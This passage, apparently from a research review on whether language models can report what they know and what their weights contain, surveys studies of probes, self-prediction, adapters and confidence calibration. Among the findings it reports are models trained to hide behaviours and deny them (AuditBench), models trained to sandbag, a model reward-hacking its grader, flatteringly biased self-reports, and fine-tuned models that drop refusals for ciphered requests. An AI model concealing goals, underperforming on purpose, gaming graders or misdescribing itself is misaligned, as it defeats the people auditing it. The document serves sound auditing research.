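Locating an injection may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to use the activations of OLMo 3 32B to find which of nine sentences they had altered. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe even beat chance on an untrained network with random weights.

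The injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model that reports it may have no wider access to its own processing. The model also did worse than the probe, an outside method that needs little compute, so it probably fails the stricter standard of Song, Lederman and colleagues. The probe did need labelled examples and access to the activations, which a chatbot's users don't have. The early result also matters for denials, because a model's activations can contain information clearly enough for a simple classifier to read it while the model's answers show no sign of it.

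### What models say about their own behaviour

People who ask a chatbot about itself usually want to know something broader than its next word or its current activations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the largest test of such general self-descriptions. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, on topics such as demographic bias, exam knowledge, lying under pressure and blackmail. They tested nine models, but report twelve because they count Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, with and without reasoning.

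Each evaluation consists of several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject. The researchers measured how often the model dropped a correct answer in each subject when a user insisted on a different one, then asked the model to predict these rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

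They varied how much information the model received, and compared its answers about itself with answers that involved no self-knowledge. These are the average correlations:

| Information provided | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves | Outside model asked about this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 | – |
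| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | – | – | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | – |

When a model was given only a description, its account of itself barely predicted its behaviour. Seeing the exact test items helped, but it helped just as much when the model was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself (the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error). Other models' accounts of themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own account did. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, also predicted a model's behaviour from its record better than the model itself did. The best predictor, at +0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which required no questions.

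Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's item-based predictions with every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with the model's own (0.27). The models behaved alike in the exam-knowledge test, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, but most of the variation in the tests of bias and of rule-breaking by an airline's customer-service agent was model-specific. Similar behaviour therefore doesn't explain the small difference between the correlations, and the predictions mostly failed to capture what was specific to each model. Item-based self-predictions did add a little information (a partial correlation of 0.12) to the average behaviour of other models, but a model that read the test items well could have achieved this without any self-knowledge.

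Asking a model about itself did consistently make its answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On exam knowledge, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way to an insistent user on any subject. In a test of misuse under pressure, questions about any named model got the same denial in every situation, while questions about AI agents in general got answers that varied.

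The frontier models were not significantly better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the margin of error allows for a modest advantage. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly described an earlier version of the model. The improvement did not extend widely to other kinds of behaviour.

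Their explanation is that models are trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, but ordinary training doesn't reward them for tracking their own tendencies. They add that no single forward pass represents how often a model behaves a certain way across many situations, so the model has nothing to read that rate from.

### Preferences that models learned and then reported

Models have done better at reporting preferences that experimenters trained into them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers set the importance of each attribute at random, from −100 to +100, so a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50 choices for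 each character but not the importance scores.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how much each attribute counted. The correlation between the reported importance and the importance implied by the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common sense as the explanation. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Singh and colleagues, who consider this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, say the same training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

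An outsider who saw only the question could not have given these answers, but one who could present the models with enough choices could work out the preferences, as the researchers did. The training may also have stored a description of each preference alongside the preference, so that the model recalls a fact about Macbeth without examining anything. Plunkett and colleagues leave this open. This possibility is a serious objection to calling the result introspection, but it matters less to the question of what the weights contain. The models learned the preferences from examples that never stated them and could still put them into words, although the questions cued them by naming every attribute.

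Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tracked how Qwen3 32B developed the ability to report its own preferences. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their new preferences accurately, and two of them tended to report the reverse of what they chose. A model can therefore use information in its weights consistently while describing it wrongly.

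Atkinson and colleagues also found that choosing and reporting relied on more of the same weights in models that reported accurately. Their measure of this sharing averaged 0.34 for accurate models and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. An inspector could in principle use such a measure without understanding the report or knowing the right answer. So far it can separate groups of models, but the groups' scores overlap too much to judge an individual model.

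### From behaviour to stored content

Except for those on trained preferences, these experiments concern a model's behaviour or its momentary activations, and none tested whether a model can report which texts or personal details its weights contain. An injected concept is present in the activations while the model answers, but Ana's phone number, if the weights contain it, doesn't affect the activations until a prompt brings it up. So even a model that could detect every injected concept would have nothing to detect when asked to list the phone numbers it stores or to confirm that it stores none.

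The negative results don't fully apply here either. A model doesn't need introspection to recite the first line of a novel. Self-simulation might help with a question such as "Could you complete this sentence from the novel?", because the model may be able to work out the next word before answering yes or no. If Binder and colleagues' results are a guide, this would work for a name or a single word but not for a chapter. The closest tests so far examine whether models know which factual questions they can answer.

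The flattering bias could well affect questions about stored content, since admitting to storing private phone numbers would make a chatbot look bad. None of the studies above measured this, but Ana could use Blandfort and Pawar's comparison by asking the chatbot whether chatbots in general would know the phone number of someone like her. If it gives the same answer it gave about itself, she has no reason to think the first answer was specific to this model.

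Comparing the chatbot with a nearly identical one would be a stronger test. Suppose a developer trained a second chatbot on the same data except for the tennis club's page. If both chatbots said "I don't have that information", Ana couldn't tell from the reply whether the page had left her number in the first chatbot's weights. Training a second commercial chatbot for this purpose would be extremely expensive, but experimenters can make the same comparison cheaply by teaching a new fact to one copy of a model and leaving another copy unchanged.

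## Experiments with planted content: can a model say what it was taught?

If a developer teaches an invented phone number to only one of two copies of a model, the developer knows that this copy should report the number and the other should report nothing. The model is also less likely to be right by luck, because the number appears nowhere else in its training data. Any number the untaught copy reports is made up, so the developer can count these inventions.

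Such experiments cost very little. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained more than 40,000 updates to small models, and the computing for each update cost about two cents or less.

### Recalling every entry in a diary

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested whether a model can recall everything it has learned about one person and then stop. They invented thousands of diarists, each with one to eight diary entries containing random details such as "Time: Morning". Each entry was a separate training document. They fine-tuned models on all the entries and, for 90% of the diarists, on a worked answer to the request "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order." They then made the same request about diarists without worked answers. An answer counted as correct only if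 it reproduced every entry without error and added no invented ones.

With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million parameters answered 91.9% of these requests correctly. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters scored 21.6%, and the smallest Flan-T5 model, with 80 million, scored 13.1%. A model that recalled every entry perfectly but chose the number of entries at random would score about the same as the Flan-T5 model, at one in eight, or 12.5%. When the researchers merged each person's entries into a single training document, all the Flan-T5 models became almost perfect. So the smallest Flan-T5 model could store the entries but could not collect them from separate documents.

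All three families improved with size, though at different rates. Flan-T5 began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only on the two largest datasets. Architecture doesn't fully explain these differences, because the small Pythia model more than doubled its score, to 45.5%, when the researchers trained it from random weights instead of its pretrained ones.

The request is partly an inventory question, since it names the person but not the entries. It also contains a small absence question, because a model that stops after Tom's fourth entry implies that there is no fifth. The better models were usually right about this, which is more than the theory might lead one to expect, but the setting made the task much easier. The entries had consecutive numbers, so a model could recall them one after another until there was no next one, and it had practised on thousands of worked examples.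 When the researchers started an answer with the second entry, the models continued with the third. Private details scattered over the web have no such numbering. Prato and colleagues also caution that they did not test topics from the models' original training.

### Describing a behaviour without practice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can sometimes describe that behaviour, even though the training examples only demonstrate it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues reused three of Betley's settings in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer risky gambles to safe ones, another to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself.

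The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The risk-taking model described itself correctly every time, and the insecure-code model did so in 82% to 85% of answers. The models with a secret word revealed their aim in 56% to 72% of answers, depending on the word and the type of fine-tuning.

These rates are high, but many of the questions hinted at the answer. The question about risk offers only two options, and one of the questions about the secret word lists ten candidates, including "ring". The models may also have a simpler way to answer than examining what they have learned. Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with a fixed list of numbers, added to the activations at one layer whatever the prompt, and the models described the behaviour about as often as the fine-tuned ones did. So the training seems to work partly as a constant push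 towards, say, risk. That push could make a model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers.

Self-ratings can also track changes in behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned into harmful behaviour rated themselves as more harmful, and that the ratings moved back after corrective training. The pattern was clear in models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker in those fine-tuned on code.

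Models do much worse on open-ended questions about more specific content. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on a hundred versions of one invented news story, then asked the models which headline they had been trained on. A judging model gave every answer the lowest possible score. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to report what they have learned.

### Training a model to report on an update

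Goel and colleagues developed Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that uses adapters, which leave the model's original weights fixed. They first choose a topic, such as the NBA, and write answers to 270 everyday questions, mentioning the topic in every answer. They then train an adapter on these answers so that the model brings up basketball, but only when a message begins with a secret code. Without the code, the model behaves normally. They repeat this for thousands of topics, training a separate adapter for each.

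Next they train a single reporting adapter. They attach it to the model together with one of the topic adapters and ask, "What topic were you trained on?" They adjust only the reporting adapter, to make the right topic more probable, then repeat this with the next topic adapter. The question is always the same, so the reporting adapter can succeed only by using the difference each topic adapter makes to the model. After training on 4,660 topics, they test it on 100 new ones.

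A second experiment used news. For each invented headline, the researchers had a model write 100 stories that spread the content over many sentences, so that no sentence resembled the headline. They trained an adapter on each set of stories, and then a reporting adapter on 8,760 of the results. A judging model scored the reports from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). The average scores for Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, were:

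| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Asking it 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| Using a prompt known to bring out the content | 4.73 | 3.65 |
| Adding the reporting adapter trained for this task | 4.76 | 4.22 |
| Adding the reporting adapter trained for the other task | 1.22 | 1.25 |

(In the second and third rows, another model read the answers and guessed the content.)

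The reporting adapter named hidden topics almost perfectly without receiving the secret code. An AI agent that could send up to 100 messages to the model, and compare the replies with those of the original, rarely found the topic. So trained reporting can beat an outsider who is limited to asking questions, though an outsider who can train and attach adapters is in a much stronger position. (Whether this amounts to privileged access depends on which outsider one has in mind.)

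The third row shows that a trained report adds little if someone already knows a prompt that brings the content out. For the news stories, the prompt was just "Please generate a short news story", the same one the researchers had used in training. Running it and summarising the result recovered most of the headline.

Each adapter was also useless for the other task, as the last row shows, so the researchers had not taught the model a general skill of describing what it had learned. They then tried to train an adapter to report the secret codes. The models clearly used these codes, since they responded differently when a message contained the right one, but the adapter named none of the 100 test codes correctly for any of the five models tested.

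### Reporting many kinds of behaviour

Training on a broader set of examples gave much better transfer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built nearly 700 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, in eight categories. One introduces errors when a user asks it to fix spelling, one always recommends the cheapest house, and others play harmful characters, such as an adviser who downplays fire risks. As in Goel's method, they trained a single adapter to make each version describe its own behaviour.

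They then added a second stage to discourage the adapter from making things up. They collected its reports on models it had not been trained on, had another model score them for accuracy, and trained the adapter to favor accurate reports over inaccurate ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had hidden behaviours, such as quietly promoting one country's interests, and were trained not to confess to them. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. Used on its own, the adapter correctly described the behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

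It also transferred to nine models that someone could have produced by abusing a commercial fine-tuning service. The models refused harmful requests in plain English but complied when the requests were in a cipher. In 57.8% of runs, five guesses drawn from the adapter's reports included the loss of refusals. The reports never mentioned the cipher, whose name had appeared only in users' messages during training.

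One model had learned 52 related habits, all of which served a hidden goal of exploiting the system that graded its answers. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of these habits with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, the model never named the goal, so an auditor would have learned about many more of the habits but missed their purpose.

With the adapter, the share of correct reports on new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7% in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% in the one with 14 billion, while without it the share stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories of behaviour also improved reports on familiar kinds of behaviour, but the gain on AuditBench levelled off at about five categories.

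All these behaviours were planted. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead covers 213 adapters that people had published online for their own purposes. The researchers measured how each adapter had changed the model's responses to harmful requests, often as an unintended side effect. They then asked the model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in categories such as fraud and cyberattacks.

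Without training, Qwen3-14B versions were right only 12.9% of the time on a set of unseen adapters, well below the 33.3% expected from guessing. A standard reporting adapter raised this to 71.6%, and the researchers' improved design raised it to 72.6%. However, always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.6%, and a simple classifier trained on the activations scored 66.4%. The trained reports seem to carry some information about real fine-tuning, but much less than the gain over the untrained model suggests.

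### Reports of things that aren't there

Training a model to report planted behaviour also teaches it that there is usually some behaviour to report. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports. The adapter tends to report behaviours used in its training even when a model lacks them, especially for the original model with nothing planted in it. For one of the cipher models, the top guess was that the model discouraged people from seeking emergency medical care, which the researchers identify as a common false report, and the correct guess came second.

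False reports weaken the evidence that any single report provides. Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that another team had trained to sandbag, meaning to do badly on purpose. The adapter described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of its reports on these models and in 15.8% of its reports on comparable models that did not sandbag. Such a report therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model sandbags. If an auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance of sandbagging, one report would raise it to about 19%.

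Partly correct reports can be even more misleading. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover skill documents, which are short sets of instructions for a task such as reviewing code, from adapters made from those documents. One of their methods trained a second model to turn an adapter's weights into a document. This model recovered 22.7% of the original's key instructions, but it still recovered 22.5% of them when given the adapter for a different skill, so it was mostly writing what skill documents usually contain.

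Attaching the adapter to its model and training the combination to write the document worked far better. This recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions, compared with only 1.3% to 1.5% when the wrong adapter was attached. The reports therefore depended on the weights, although the original documents did not support about 39% of their claims. Running the weights revealed much more here than studying the numbers, which is relevant to the idea that an AI agent could open its own weight file and read it.

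### Asking with no hint of the topic

*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) comes closest so far to testing an inventory question. Goel's prompts at least revealed that the answer was a topic or a headline. Chen and colleagues used general prompts, such as a request to summarise the knowledge change the model had just experienced, and chose them independently of what they had planted, so the prompts gave no clue to the subject.

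The researchers planted 8,592 facts, mostly scientific and general knowledge, and 8,592 behaviours in Qwen3-14B, one at a time. Each update came from eight questions and answers that expressed the same fact or demonstrated the same behaviour. The researchers kept a fact only if the model failed to answer a question about it before the update and succeeded afterwards. This rules out failed planting as the explanation if the model later fails to report the fact.

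The reader is a second copy of the same model. For each training example, the researchers temporarily added a different update to the reader's weights, gave it a general prompt, and trained it to produce the correct description while keeping the update fixed.

A quarter of the examples were controls. In the no-change control, the update consisted entirely of zeros, and the right answer was that there was nothing new to report. Without such examples, the reader could learn to describe something every time it was asked. In the random-noise control, the researchers added random numbers to the weights, and the right answer was that these contained nothing to describe. This control prevents the reader from treating any change to its weights as a sign that it has learned something. The reader soon learned the expected replies to both. This is only partly reassuring, because zeros and noise may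 be easier to recognise than a real update whose content differs from the reader's description.

The final test used 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours, with 100 attempts to describe each. Another model judged whether each description was complete. A complete description of a fact had to include the subject, the claim about that subject and any necessary qualification. At least one of the 100 attempts was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours.

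Even these figures overstate how well the method works. For facts, there were 10,000 attempts, 100 for each fact. Only two facts were described correctly at least once, so between 2 and 200 attempts were correct, or 0.02% to 2%. The researchers could pick out the correct descriptions because they knew the answers. Someone who didn't would have a hundred descriptions of each update and no easy way to choose between them.

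The reader did extract some information from the updates, as a swap test showed. The researchers measured how probable it found the correct description when they attached the matching update, and when they attached the update for a different item of the same type. The difference averaged 0.1255 per token, in natural logarithms. For a description of 20 tokens, this gives

e^(20 × 0.1255) ≈ 12

so the matching update made the right description about 12 times more probable. That would be useful for choosing among a few candidates. It is far too little to find one fact among the millions that a model could name, if the description was very improbable to begin with.

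The researchers had kept only facts that the model could give when asked about them directly. With no hint of the topic, however, the reader failed to produce 98 of these 100 facts, even in a hundred attempts each. By the earlier rule for failed attempts, such a failure would lower the probability that an update contains a particular fact only from 50% to about 49.5%.

### Why behaviours are easier to report than facts

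A behaviour such as preferring risk affects the model's answers to many different prompts. It can already be active while the model answers a question about itself, as the constant push in Bozoukov's experiments suggests. Shenoy and colleagues looked for signs of this in a model that had learned to add safety warnings to every sentence. Even without the reporting adapter, words related to the behaviour became more likely in the middle layers and became less likely again before the last layer. The adapter seemed to strengthen an existing signal. Consistent with this, a very small adapter on one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance.

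A planted fact about a chemical reaction, for example, leaves no such trace until a prompt mentions the reaction, and a general request to describe what the model has learned does not mention it.

Facts also leave less room for error. A description of a behaviour can be right in several wordings and levels of detail, but a phone number is wrong if only the area code is right. Under Shenoy's grading instructions, for example, "I sandbag on math problems" counts as correct for a model that does so on number theory. Chen and colleagues required a complete description of the behaviour, so lenient grading cannot explain their whole gap, but their behaviours came from seven broad categories and were probably easier to guess.

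Other results suggest that "fact" and "behaviour" are not quite the right categories. Goel's models reported invented news events well, although these are facts. The researchers had planted them as replies to a request for any news story, so a very general prompt could bring them out. No model could report the secret codes, even though they were part of a behaviour. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can reveal what it does by starting to do it, but that to report a code it must work backwards from the response to the input that triggers it. Models have similar trouble reversing a fact.

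Swadha and colleagues found the same kind of exception. When they trained adapters only on answers that followed a skill document, never on its text, their trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. A document of several hundred words contains many separate rules, most of which apply only to particular requests. A behaviour seems to be easy to report if it is simple and shows up almost everywhere. A phone number that a model gives out only after one line from a tennis club's page meets neither condition.

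### From one update to a whole model

The Imprint Reader had to describe a single item, which the researchers had deliberately added to a shared model through an update. The rest of the model stayed the same across examples, so the reader could learn to ignore it. A request to list what a whole pre-trained model contains has no such fixed background, because anything in the weights could be an answer and "what you just learned" doesn't refer to anything specific.

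Shenoy and colleagues tested a small step in this direction with two AuditBench behaviours. They usually planted a behaviour after training the reporting adapter. For comparison, they also trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour, without ever requiring the adapter to report it during training. Correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. That is still better than the 0% without an adapter, and it suggests that the skill is not limited to recent changes. But the behaviours were still deliberately planted, and each model had only one.

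Training data would be another obstacle. Chen and colleagues could make over 17,000 updates because each took only 64 training steps. To train a reader for whole models in the same way, a developer would need many pre-trained models and a reliable account of what each had retained. Nobody has such an account for even one large model. A developer could instead plant a few thousand invented phone numbers during a model's original training and test how many a reporting method finds. This would measure the method's miss rate for numbers planted in that way, but perhaps not for a real number that appeared once in an unusual context.

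Much of this difficulty goes away when the question names the item. Shenoy and colleagues trained one version of their adapter on yes-or-no questions as well, and it was right more than 90% of the time when they asked whether a model had a particular behaviour. The equivalent for facts is to ask a model whether it knows the answer to a given question, and researchers can test this on knowledge that nobody planted.

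## Do models know which facts they know?

When a model claims to know the answer to a trivia question, researchers can ask for the answer and check it. The evidence is more favourable to models here than for any form of self-knowledge discussed so far, but the question is narrower. A model may correctly judge whether it can answer one question without any idea of what else its weights contain.

### Two ways to score confidence

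Suppose a chatbot answers five questions and states its confidence in each answer:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are correct. This chatbot's average confidence was 70%, but it got only 60% of the answers right, so it was somewhat overconfident. (A real test would need far more than five answers.)

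AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The chatbot put five of them in the correct order and failed only on questions 3 and 4, so

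AUROC = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a chatbot that answers 60% of questions correctly would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 60% confidence every time. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, matters more to someone asking about a single item, because the chatbot would state 60% whether or not it knew that item.

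### Early results

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, compared the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 assigned to their answers with how often those answers were right. They asked whether the models were well calibrated, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made them considerably less accurate and less well calibrated, so they had more trouble judging that the right answer was missing.

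The researchers also trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". After models were trained on trivia, their P(IK) estimates also helped separate the mathematics and coding questions they could answer from those they couldn't, although the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new subjects.

A model could predict which questions it can answer by judging how hard they are for anyone. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting what it knew than what the other knew. This is evidence that the models had some privileged access to their own knowledge, though much of their skill may still have come from judging which questions are hard.

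### Stated confidence in recent models

Most users can only ask a model to state its confidence as a number, and how well that number tracks correctness depends heavily on the model. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer trivia questions and state their confidence at the same time. On the 99 questions kept for the analysis, AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively, but they are far above chance.

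The models' stated confidence in the same answer depended on how the request for it was worded. Paraphrasing the request, or asking for the chance that the answer was wrong, moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. Repeating the question was a poor way to catch errors. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, the model gave the same wrong answer on all three further attempts.

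At the other extreme, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, but its AUROC was 0.471, so the stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. About 68% of its answers were both confident and wrong. Large companies' models also differ widely. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.522 for GPT-4o and 0.812 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the questions were about tables and did not test stored knowledge.

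A model's confidence can also rank items usefully when its probabilities are wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found this in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, which tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometry. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.714, but its probabilities were miscalibrated. This too was a test of ability, since nobody had written down the answers for the model to learn.

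Questions about the exact wording of books come closer to the subject of stored content. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, included 50 of them in a set of 200 four-option questions. One asks for the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score

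0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 over all 200 questions. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, largely because it was overconfident about the wording of books and about spatial puzzles.

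Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused questions about the wording of books, mostly on copyright grounds. The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, although a refusal doesn't show whether the model could supply the word.

### Where the number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) provides evidence that the percentage a model states as its confidence reflects an assessment of its answer, at least in three open models, the largest of which was Gemma 3 27B. The model computes this assessment while it writes the answer, holds it in the activations just after the answer, and uses it when asked for a number. The assessment contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

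Much of that information can be lost before it reaches the user. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), simple probes on the activations of small models have reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the models' stated confidence was near chance.

If chatbots in general assess an answer as they write it, Ana should ask for her number first and then ask how confident the chatbot is. If she only asks "Do you know my number?", there may be no answer for it to assess.

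### Games that need no self-report

Researchers can also avoid asking a model for its confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) designed two games that reward a model for using information about itself.

In the Delegate Game, the model sees a record of how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then gets new questions and tries to get the team as many right answers as possible by either answering each one or passing it to the teammate. Ackerman had already tested the model on these questions and could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong.

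The effect was real but weak in the 17 models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. The correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer it never exceeded 0.3, after controlling for surface cues such as topic and length. For models whose probabilities are available, Ackerman could instead measure how undecided the model had been between the options, and the correlation then reached almost 0.5. Newer models tended to do better.

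Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate ever outscored the better of the two working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. How developers train models to behave may be part of the problem, since OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate.

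*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a separate experiment on whether models' internal confidence affects their decisions to answer. Directly changing the models' activations changed how often they declined to answer, and shifts in their confidence accounted for about 67% of the effect.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out which answer it would give. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt says that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. In the control version, the prompt says only that the answer was lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Ackerman could rule out simpler strategies, such as picking an implausible option or answering more randomly, on both sets of questions only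 for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models that did well here did not always delegate well, so these seem to be separate skills.

### Recognising an answer and recalling it

An interim report on the same project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found a large difference between question formats. Eight of 11 models improved their scores on multiple-choice science questions by delegating, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when those questions were made multiple-choice, and performance on the science questions fell substantially when the options were removed.

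The report's own analysis weakens the apparent conclusion that models can recognise an answer they know but can't tell in advance whether they could recall it. A model's score also falls if it delegates too often, or if it changes a right answer to a wrong one during the game, which happened more with short factual answers. In every format, most models showed significant self-knowledge on a measure that avoids both problems. Ackerman's final analysis found no significant difference between formats (p = 0.08).

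Models therefore don't need to see the options to judge what they know, although the options make it easier to turn that judgement into a better score. The gap between recognition and recall is better established for the stored facts themselves. Calderon and colleagues found that the models they tested recognised answers they could not produce. They compare this to the human "feeling of knowing", in which people correctly predict that they would recognise an answer they can't recall.

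A multiple-choice question might therefore detect a phone number that a direct question misses. Ana could offer the chatbot four numbers, one of them hers. One correct choice would be weak evidence, since a guess succeeds a quarter of the time, but researchers could repeat the test with many people. Ana would have to reveal her number to take part.

### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

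In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of the mechanism behind these judgements in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, counting a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

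One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men", while the known-name feature was active on the correct names.

Changing these features changed which questions the model answered. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest chat model decline nearly every question about unknown names, and could even make it decline one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from a version of Gemma without chat training, so chat training probably connected an existing signal to the reply "I don't know".

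In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks this model a question. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates other features that suppress the default ones, and the model answers "Basketball". The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the suppressing features, so the model replies that it has no record of him. When the researchers activated those features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. These experiments needed unusually strong interventions, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the account covers only part of the mechanism.

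### Familiar names with missing facts

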